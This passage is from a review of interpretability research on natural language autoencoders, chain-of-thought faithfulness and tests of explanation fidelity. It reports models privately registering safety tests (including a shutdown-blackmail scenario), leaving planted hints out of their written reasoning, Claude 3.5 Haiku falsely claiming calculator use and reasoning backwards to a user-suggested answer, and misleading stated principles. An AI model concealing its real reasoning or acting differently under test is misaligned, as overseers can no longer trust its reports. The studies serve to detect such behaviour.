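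In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the activation influences the choice but question what it represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it the model's belief about the situation. It could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, since the same change to the activation would shift any of these in the same direction.

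### Signs that a model suspects a test

Safety tests are informative only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Some models write that they suspect a test, but a model could also register that it is being tested without writing so. In one simulation, Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to shut it down. It did not, and its written reasoning expressed no suspicion of a test, but the NLA text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

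To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had another model check the descriptions for references to a test. They counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions contained one. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of responses were test-aware, and on 7 of those 10 the written output contained no mention of a test. For comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% on a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% on a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to share.

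Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect its suspicion. They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a pattern associated with being tested, and the measured rate rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same in every case, though some differences were small enough to be chance.

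Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing exam-like formatting would respond to these changes in the same way. The experiments show that something inside the model tracks the difference between tests and real use, but it remains unclear whether this is a belief about being tested. The percentages are also hard to interpret, because sampling more tokens would produce more hits. On the blackmail test, the NLA method flagged fewer responses than reading the model's own writing did. Even for tokens next to a written suspicion, the descriptions often showed no sign of it. The measure is still useful for seeing which of two versions of a test looks more artificial to the model, but a low rate doesn't establish that the model mistook a test for real use.

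### Confabulation

Verbalizers also confabulate, producing fluent but false statements. The description of the carrot couplet quoted a line about wearing a white jacket that was not in the prompt. In another case, the text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly identified the topic as a person's real name, but gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell instead.

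This pattern is typical. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split descriptions into separate claims and check each one against the text. Claims about the theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean history, the verbalizer correctly identified the Joseon dynasty but also named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were at least related to the subject. The compliance analyst could likewise get a description that names the right industry but the wrong parent company, an error that is dangerous because it looks plausible.

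Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also made the reconstructor's output worse on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read descriptions for themes and look for independent evidence before relying on a specific claim. All these checks used claims about the input text, which anyone can verify, so the results may not carry over to claims about the model's reasoning.

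Neither of two studies found that better reconstruction made the descriptions more accurate. In the Claude NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as more training improved reconstruction. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, repeated the training on three open models and found that confabulation rose. They also examined four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were either unsupported or contradicted by the text. The two teams studied different models and counted false claims differently, which may explain why their trends differ.

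The descriptions are still informative. Given only the description, a language model could pick the true continuation of a text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Evidently, a mostly inaccurate description can contain enough correct hints to identify the passage.

### Does the information come from the model?

A verbalizer is a language model with its own knowledge. If it can recover the words "United States" from an activation, it can name the dollar as the currency whether or not the target model had represented the currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested whether earlier verbalizers supplied anything that the input text alone wouldn't. "Privileged" here describes information that an analyst can get from the activations but not by prompting the model.

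A common benchmark asks questions such as which country a food comes from or which sport an athlete plays. A verbalizer trained to answer questions about Llama 3.1's activations was right 64% of the time. The ordinary Llama model, given the input text and no activations, also scored 64%. With Ministral, the verbalizer scored 61%, and the ordinary model given only the text scored 68%. High scores on this benchmark therefore don't show that a verbalizer reveals anything about the target model.

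The team then trained target models on biographies of invented people with invented foods, sports and countries. The targets learned these facts, but the verbalizers recovered none of them. In the reverse experiment, the verbalizers had learned the biographies and the targets had not. A faithful verbalizer should have found nothing, but the verbalizers gave the invented answers 12–50% of the time, depending on the method and the question. Some of these may have been lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. An analyst can't tell from such an answer which model supplied it.

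Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with their more broadly trained oracles. The target had learned facts about fictional people, and the prompt contained only a name. The oracles for open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. Together with the Taboo results, this shows that verbalizers can recover some information that isn't in the input but miss most of it, at least when the facts are arbitrary.

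Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for information that a model picks up from a text but can't report when asked. They asked the open model Qwen3-8B to estimate a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's author. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with NLA descriptions of its own activations than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so someone who only wants to know about the author could use a stronger model instead. The descriptions are more useful to an auditor who wants to know what a particular model has inferred, such as whether a model that screens loan applications has picked up the applicant's native language. Even then, the verbalizer that writes the descriptions may have made part of the inference itself.

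### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld raise a more basic objection. A text can contain enough information to reconstruct an activation well without correctly describing what the activation does. They imagine a description with two claims, that the activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. If the first claim is enough for the reconstruction, deleting the second wouldn't affect the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only if the new words happened to change the reconstruction. An intervention on the model could distinguish the second claim from its false replacement, because they predict different changes in the model's output.

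Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a general version of this. Take any NLA and swap the words in every description according to a fixed rule σ, so that "rabbit" becomes "mouse" and vice versa. Then have the reconstructor undo the swap before it reads the text. With V for the verbalizer and R for the reconstructor, the round trip is:

R(σ⁻¹(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

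The reconstruction and its score are unchanged, but a person now reads about a mouse where the original description mentioned a rabbit. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore can't guarantee that the text is true when read as ordinary English. The proof doesn't show that real NLAs swap meanings like this. The warm start ties the words to their usual meanings, and the translation and paraphrase tests suggest that the words mostly keep them.

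Real NLAs seem to have the weakness that Šekrst and Geld describe. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) took 1,517 specific claims from the descriptions of a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replaced them one at a time with false ones. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. That figure is a lower bound, because the test often missed information that the activation was known to contain. Paraphrasing the text hardly affected the score, but masking the content words ruined it. The reconstruction evidently depended mostly on the text's general subject.

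Denamganaï tested whether a reader can use NLA descriptions to tell true details of a conversation from false ones. For about 95 real conversations with each of two open models, a language model wrote a short true account and several false versions with one or two details changed. A second language model then had to pick the true account using only the NLA description. The wording of the accounts can give the answer away, so Denamganaï also ran the test with a description from an unrelated conversation as a baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B, the score was 0.563 with the wrong description and 0.615 with the right one, so the right description closed 12% of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1. On Gemma-3-12B, it closed about 25%. Reading the conversation itself closed 92–100%. The descriptions were much better for identifying which of several conversations an activation came from.

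An activation oracle did no better, closing 19% of the gap on Gemma, but Denamganaï gave it only the generic request "Describe this text.", which isn't how an auditor would normally use an oracle. The true accounts were also about the conversation, which an analyst can read directly. A harder test was about the model's reasoning. The model answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then again without it to show whether the hint had changed the answer. A simple classifier trained on the activations could partly detect the hint's influence, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint.

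Bazzani and Mossing used a similar task, and their scores stopped improving early in training. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Denamganaï's classifier is evidence against this as a general rule. But Denamganaï read the activation just before the answer, at the best of nine positions, while Bazzani and Mossing read it at the hint. The amount of information may therefore depend on the position at which the activation is read.

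Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They present the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to check by other means, as they did in the 491 and language-switching cases. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best in cases where analysts have the least need for it. A graph can confirm an early calculation, and a search can find faulty training data. But if an auditor suspects deception or a hidden aim in a real model, there may be no independent check, leaving only the description to rely on.

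### Attempts to reduce false claims

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to what the training rewards. The standard reconstructor has to return a single best guess. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows this down to north or south. The midpoint between north and south is the same as the midpoint of all four, so the best guess does not improve and the verbalizer earns no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation as well as the description and has it remove the noise. If the noisy copy could be north or east, the description "north or south" now shows that the activation is north, so the verbalizer earns a reward.

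| Target model | False or unsupported claims, standard NLA | False or unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on facts about the text, standard NLA | Accuracy on facts about the text, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The accuracy columns show how often another model could correctly answer questions about the text from the description alone. Flow-NLA reduced false claims on all three models while leaving accuracy almost unchanged. Most claims were still unsupported, so an analyst would have to be nearly as cautious with the descriptions as before.

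Bazzani and Mossing reward accuracy directly. After 500 rounds of standard training on Qwen3-8B, they added 50 rounds in which Claude Opus 4.8 compared the descriptions with the text and rewarded claims that were specific and correct. This substantially improved accuracy. It made the verbalizer somewhat worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted into the activations, but had no other clear drawback. When they instead penalised false claims throughout training, the verbalizer's descriptions became vague. For a notice about a Korean language programme that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the standard NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola, while the NLA penalised throughout training described an "academic event" involving Korean language or culture.

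The reward covers only claims that the judge can check against the text or its likely continuations. Claims about the model's inner state don't affect the reward, so the training doesn't directly encourage accuracy in them. Dingeto proposes training the target model instead, with an added term that keeps chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A simple classifier can then check a verbalizer's claims about those facts. This worked almost perfectly on toy models. On a small real language model with 160 million weights, the classifier could read the chosen facts reliably, but the verbalizer stated them correctly only about 45% of the time. Developers would also have to choose the facts in advance, so the method wouldn't help detect an aim that nobody suspected.

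Bazzani and Mossing also had the verbalizer read many layers at once, because some information is clearer in layers other than the one it was trained on. For six of the Taboo models, the standard NLA found the secret word more reliably in an early layer than in its training layer. To cover long transcripts more efficiently, they averaged activations over a stretch of text. This made secret words harder to find, since the signal was concentrated at one token, but it helped detect invented facts that extended over several tokens, such as a licence record the model made up because a tool was broken.

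Longer training had mixed effects. Every score improved in the first 100 rounds, and the NLAs kept getting better at finding secret words for most of the training. But they later became worse at dating books and at describing how the model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. A developer who selects the version with the best reconstruction may therefore give an auditor a worse tool for her question.

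## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reached its answer?

When a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, it answers 95. If asked how, it describes the school method: add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the model's circuits instead use two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and one that works out the last digit. The estimate is near 92 and the last digit is 5, which together give 95. The researchers found the same paths when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model had described carrying.

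Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own strategy for doing it. When the model explains how it added 36 and 59, it describes a correct method that it didn't use, and a reader can't tell this from the text.

Analysts see a model's written reasoning more often than any other process-level explanation, because any chatbot can produce it on request. A graph or a verbalizer requires access to the model's activations and a lot of preparation.

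### Before the answer and after it

Haiku wrote its explanation after it had answered, so the explanation can't have influenced the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and a language model processes its own earlier text as it writes, so the answer can depend on the chain of thought. If a model writes that a supplier's parent company is based in Malta, it can use "Malta" in the next step. This is partly why reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, often give better answers.

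*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted sentences into models' reasoning, for example one saying that the model should avoid mentioning Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. These sentences changed what the models wrote, but the models didn't mention the influence afterwards.

A chain of thought can also be incomplete, because the model doesn't have to write down everything that affected its answer. The answer may even be fixed before the model writes the first step, in which case the steps only justify it.

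### Planting a hint

One way to look for omissions is to plant an influence in the prompt and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models that anyone can download and run:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
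3. Count the hint as influential if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases only, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Young credits Turpin and colleagues with establishing this approach in 2023. They added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, and found that these systematically changed models' answers although the reasoning never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six types of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

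Young used the same six types of hint on 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice its 2025 figure, but this isn't good evidence that the model had improved, because Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging the hint. Young's main figures come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A more lenient check, which accepted phrases such as "the professor said", raised the rate from 69.7% to 82.6% overall and from 53.9% to 97.3% for the professor hint. Evidently, the reasoning often mentions the professor without treating the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

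An analyst who sees only the final answer learns much less. A keyword search found mentions of the influential hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress mention of the hint, but final answers are usually short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a bank that stores only the final answers would lose most of this evidence.

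### Hints that arrive through a tool

*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including recent large ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Its setting is closer to office work, where an AI agent reads emails and files before it answers. In one scenario, the question is about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the prompt contains a cue that the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appears in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. It is either a plain summary of the preference or raw material, such as browser history, from which the model has to infer the preference.

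Among answers that matched the user's preference, the team measured how often the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to that preference. Mentioning the preference alone didn't count, so the rates aren't comparable with Young's. On all 15 models, the rate was lower for cues from a tool than for cues in the user's message, and lower for raw material than for summaries. The gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. The team also measured the share of all answers given with a cue that matched the preference without the reasoning stating such a decision. This share was higher for cues from a tool on every model, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the difference between tool and message by at most 7 points.

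This matters when an analyst uses an AI assistant to search a case file. If a colleague's email in the file treats a supplier as trustworthy and the assistant's assessment follows that view, its written reasoning may not mention the email, and the analyst might never have read it herself.

Some of the matches must be coincidences, though, because each preference has only two sides. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched the cue, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had taken no firm position without the cue, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If models ignore cues from tools more often, a larger share of the matches with those cues would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

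These figures cover only open-weight models. The closest evidence on closed models comes from Zhou and colleagues, who tested eleven frontier models. Most of these models usually left out suggestions that had influenced their answers when they listed what they had relied on.

### What an omission proves

Written reasoning that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but the rest of it may still be accurate. Suppose a model answers a pharmacology question by ruling out two of four options, then lets the professor's opinion decide between the other two. If its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, its account of how it ruled out the first two options could still be accurate. A model that does mention the professor may have invented the rest of its reasoning. The test checks only whether the model mentions one planted influence, in cases where that influence changed the answer.

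The omission can still be serious, because the missing influence may be what the analyst most needs to know. An attribution method that deletes the professor's sentence would reveal that influence, but it can't identify an intermediate step such as the parent company, which may appear in the written reasoning. An analyst can use both, taking the steps from the reasoning and checking for omissions by deleting anything that might have swayed the answer.

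Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, also object that hint tests have fewer cases to measure as models improve, because planted hints change their answers less often. This objection has some force for the strongest models, but Young's hints still changed between 20% and 45% of answers, depending on the model.

### Predicting the model's other answers

Mayne and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require misleading the model. If an explanation correctly describes how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Researchers call this property simulatability. The test works as follows:

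1. The model under test reads a case, such as a description of a patient, answers whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers choose a second real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as the patient's age and cholesterol.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both cases and the answer to the first. It predicts how the model under test will answer the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
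4. The model under test answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The improvement in accuracy depends partly on how much room there was to improve, so the team divides by that room:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.05%. This gain of 9.55 points is 34.7% of the 27.5 points needed for perfect predictions. A negative percentage would mean that the explanations made predictions worse.

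The team tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families on 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came equally from seven datasets on heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff departures, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about traffic accidents. The results are averages over five models that served as predictors. Explanations helped for every model tested, with gains from 11.0% for Qwen 3 0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B. Using chains of thought instead of the explanations written for users led to the same conclusion.

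| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Highly misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The last column gives the share of explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong answer. This share ranged from about 6% to 15% among the models for which the team reports it. In one dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. A reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would continue straight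 again.

The gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of some models, including all the Gemma models, made predictions worse. In the breast cancer and income data, misleading explanations were mostly not about sensitive characteristics. On income, for example, they were more common when the cases differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex or race.

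Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable because a model may answer the same question differently on different runs. The team estimated that even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would achieve a gain of only 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so this randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

### Where the gain comes from

A false explanation of a model's steps can still lead an observer to predict its answer correctly. Someone who believed that Haiku carries the 1 would correctly predict its answer to 36 + 58, provided the model adds correctly. Most observers could predict that answer without the explanation, so the test would show no gain. But a false explanation can improve predictions when the observer doesn't already know what the answer should be.

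Mayne and colleagues checked how much the explanation's source matters by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 models, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across the five families, explanations from other models provided between 88% and 95% of the gain from the models' own explanations. Most of the benefit therefore doesn't depend on access to the process behind the answer.

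Explanations may help partly by correcting a common mistake. Without them, the predictors often expected a changed case to produce a changed answer when it didn't. One predictor, gpt-oss-20b, made this mistake in 35.4% of such cases without explanations and 18.2% with them. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy from explanations, while the three weaker ones gained 11 to 12. An analyst who already understands a model's behaviour well may also gain less from them.

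The models' own explanations kept a small advantage, between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points, in all five model families. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't write a separate chain of thought, so it can't always come from rereading one. But it could come from a model's general views on heart disease, which may shape both its diagnoses and its explanations. The model would then describe its own criteria better than another model could, even if its explanation drew on nothing specific to the computation behind a particular diagnosis.

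A doctor who wants to know whether the model would change its answer if the patient were older may need only a useful prediction, whatever its source, though running the model on the altered case would answer her question more reliably. For an auditor who needs to know which steps the model took, the gain in prediction is only weak evidence. The experiment also didn't compare the explanations with feature attributions, so it can't show which would help an observer more.

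### Comparing the text with the circuits

A more direct check compares the written steps with the model's internal ones. Anthropic did this by hand for a few maths problems. When Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the square root of 0.64, its written steps matched its circuits, which computed the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph of its internal steps contained no sign of a calculation.

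In a third problem, the model had to multiply that cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The graph showed that it had worked backwards, dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get a cosine that would produce that answer. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's written steps led to those instead. Someone reading only the written steps would have seen an ordinary calculation. However, the researchers already suspected what they would find, and the graphs couldn't show why the model had drawn on the suggestion at all, because they hold attention fixed.

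Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, automate such comparisons. Tracing a full graph for every token in a long chain of thought takes too much memory, so their method traces only part of it:

1. In each sentence, pick a few tokens that seem to matter. These are tokens about which the model was uncertain, and whose replacement changes the rest of the sentence and what the model predicts next.
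2. Build a small attribution graph for those tokens, and have a neural network compress it into a list of numbers. This is the internal version of the sentence.
3. Average the model's activations over all the tokens in the sentence, at one middle layer. This stands for the sentence as written.
4. Link the sentences of each version into a chain, with extra links between similar sentences.
5. Measure how far apart the two chains are, both in their individual sentences and in how the sentences connect. Flag the reasoning as unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

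The team trained the system on labelled examples to assign small distances to faithful reasoning and large distances to unfaithful reasoning. On reasoning from Llama 3.1 8B about logic, common misconceptions, maths and biology, it classified between 69% and 78% of cases correctly. A language model that judged only the written reasoning scored between 53% and 74% on the same four datasets. An earlier circuit-based detector ran out of memory on two of them. The new method didn't always work on unfamiliar subjects, and its performance dropped sharply in most tests where it was trained on maths and tested on another subject, or the reverse.

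The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. The labels come from people who applied set criteria to observable signs, such as whether the steps seemed to justify an answer chosen in advance, and who had no record of the model's computation. A detector that agrees with them 78% of the time has learned to recognise reasoning that people find suspicious. If Haiku's account of carrying the 1 were in the data, a person would probably label it faithful, and the detector would be marked wrong for flagging it. The "written" side of the comparison also consists of the model's activations, so the method doesn't directly compare what a reader sees with what the model computed.

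Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, translate activations into words instead of using circuits. At each layer and at successive stages of the reasoning, they identify the words that the activations make the model more likely to write. They compare faithful and unfaithful reasoning on the same questions to find the words that best separate the two, and a simple classifier uses these words to judge new cases. Its balanced accuracy averaged 0.75 on Qwen3 and 0.74 on Llama 3.1, where guessing would score 0.5. The best competing method for each model scored about 0.65. The tests used Shen and colleagues' four subjects and human labels, plus a fifth dataset.

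An auditor can read the words as well as a score. In faithful reasoning, words about the context of the question stayed prominent throughout, and words about checking became more common towards the end. In unfaithful reasoning, the context words became less prominent early on, and words about explaining and reporting replaced them. Because these patterns are averages over many examples, they can suggest which chains of thought to check more closely, but they can't show which sentence in a particular chain is false.

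## How is the fidelity of an explanation tested?

The detectors of unfaithful reasoning learned from human labels because there is no known correct account of how a model reached its answer. An auditor with full access can read every number a network computes, but can't tell from those numbers alone which description of them is correct. Researchers therefore test fidelity indirectly, by working out what should happen if an explanation is right and checking whether it does. For example, removing a part of the input that the explanation identifies as important should lower the model's score.

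Other indirect tests involve rebuilding an activation from its description, predicting a model's answers to similar cases, or retraining the model without an example that supposedly mattered. A false explanation can pass such a test. For example, Haiku's claim that it carried the 1 would pass if the test were to predict Haiku's sums. There are also many tests to choose from. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares eight published criteria for explanations that score or select input features.

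### Keeping or removing the cited features

Many explanations name a few features as the reasons for an output. One test keeps only those features, and another removes them:

sufficiency = original score − score with only the cited features

comprehensiveness = original score − score without the cited features

Sufficiency measures how much the model's score drops when the model is given only the features the explanation cites. Comprehensiveness measures how much the score drops when those features are removed. A good explanation should therefore have low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

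Suppose a payment has a large amount and a new device, and the explanation cites only the large amount. Model 1 from the fraud example gives a score of 1 only when both features are present, while the either-feature model gives a score of 1 when at least one is.

| | Model 1 | Either-feature model |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 1 |
| Score with the large amount only | 0 | 1 |
| Score without the large amount | 0 | 1 |
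| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 1 | 0 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 1 | 0 |

For Model 1, the explanation fails the sufficiency test and passes the comprehensiveness test, and for the either-feature model the results are reversed. Passing the sufficiency test shows that the large amount can produce the score by itself. The model may still not have needed it, since the new device would have produced the same score. If the explanation passes the comprehensiveness test, the score depended on the large amount, though that may not have been the whole reason. An explanation that cites every feature tends to do well on both tests, so explanations should be the same length to be compared fairly.

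### When the criteria disagree

Neither test checks the actual numbers in an attribution. A criterion called infidelity does, by comparing the change in score that the attribution predicts with the change that occurs:

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

Shanklin and colleagues prove with a small example that these three criteria can each prefer a different explanation of the same output. A model scores a case with four features at 20. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. For sufficiency and comprehensiveness, each explanation cites its two highest-scoring features.

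| Explanation | Attributions for features 1–4 | Cited features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, so its infidelity is 0. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so its sufficiency is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. B is best on sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone produce a score of 7. C is best on comprehensiveness because removing features 3 and 4 leaves a score of 1. The model isn't especially strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The example proves that the criteria can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do in practice.

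Each criterion tests a different claim, so more careful measurement wouldn't resolve the conflict. "These two features were the reasons" could mean that the features were enough to produce the score or that the score depended on them. Shanklin and colleagues argue that requiring an explanation to be accurate doesn't determine which claim it makes. Whoever runs the test has to choose which claim to test, and should justify the choice by the question the explanation answers, the rules that govern it and the purpose it serves.

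US lenders that refuse credit must send the applicant a notice stating the principal reasons. Under the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons. Their method compares the applicant's risk score with that of an approved reference applicant, divides the difference among factors such as credit history, and lists the factors with the largest shares.

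A notice explains why the lender refused the application instead of approving it, and should show applicants where they fell short. That favours using someone who only just qualifies as the reference, as one of the regulator's examples does. The Wells Fargo illustration used a stronger profile, at the 75th percentile on each measure.

The setting doesn't determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice that lists two reasons would name missed payments and recent enquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the lender had recorded the credit use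 wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone doesn't work in every case. When either of two factors is enough to produce the result, this method fails in the same way as removing one factor at a time. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave this choice open. An auditor can still use their approach to ask the developer which claim a fidelity score tests and whether the developer chose that test before seeing the results.

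### Keeping or removing a circuit

Researchers test circuits in a similar way, by ablating components, which means replacing their activations with a neutral value such as the average over many prompts. For their grammar experiment, with m as the difference between the model's raw scores for, say, "have" and "has", Arora and colleagues calculated:

fidelity = (m with everything outside the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m for the full model − m₀)

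completeness = (m with the circuit itself ablated − m₀) / (m for the full model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the difference that remains after ablating everything. Suppose m is 5 for the full model and m₀ is 1. If m is 4.6 with only the circuit intact, its fidelity is 3.6/4 = 0.9, so the circuit keeps 90% of the model's performance. If m is 1.8 with the circuit ablated, the completeness is 0.8/4 = 0.2. A perfect circuit has a fidelity of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, low completeness is good, because it means little of the behaviour survives without the circuit.

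High fidelity shows that the circuit can reproduce most of the model's behavior on the test prompts, and low completeness shows that the rest of the model can't easily replace it. Neither score shows what the components do. The circuit can also fail on individual prompts even when its average score is good, which matters to an auditor who has to explain one decision. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that many published circuits fail strict versions of these tests.

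### Testing components instead of connections

A circuit usually consists of specific connections between components, but Makou and colleagues point out that most studies test whole components. If the circuit includes one connection from a component, the test leaves all of that component's outgoing connections intact, including those the circuit supposedly doesn't need. The test therefore measures a larger circuit than the one the researchers claim to have found.

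Makou and colleagues studied a simple copying task in five open models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with "D". To find the circuits for this task, they used an automatic method that removes the connections with the least effect. The circuits' apparent accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they tested whole components instead of only the selected connections.

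The stricter test also showed that more than one circuit can pass. The team extracted 75 circuits using tokens that were common, rare or in between in the training data. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups were enough to achieve at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Different sets of connections can apparently perform the same task, and small differences in the data affect which ones the method keeps.

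As a check, the team trained small models to use two different rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. In the six models where the rules relied on different components, the same analysis detected the difference. The analysis could have missed very small differences in the copying task, or differences within a component. An auditor who finds different circuits for two groups of loan applicants would still need to test each circuit on the other group before concluding that the model treats the groups differently.

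### Swapping activations between prompts

Ablation can show that a component matters, but not what information it carries. An interchange intervention tests a claim about that information:

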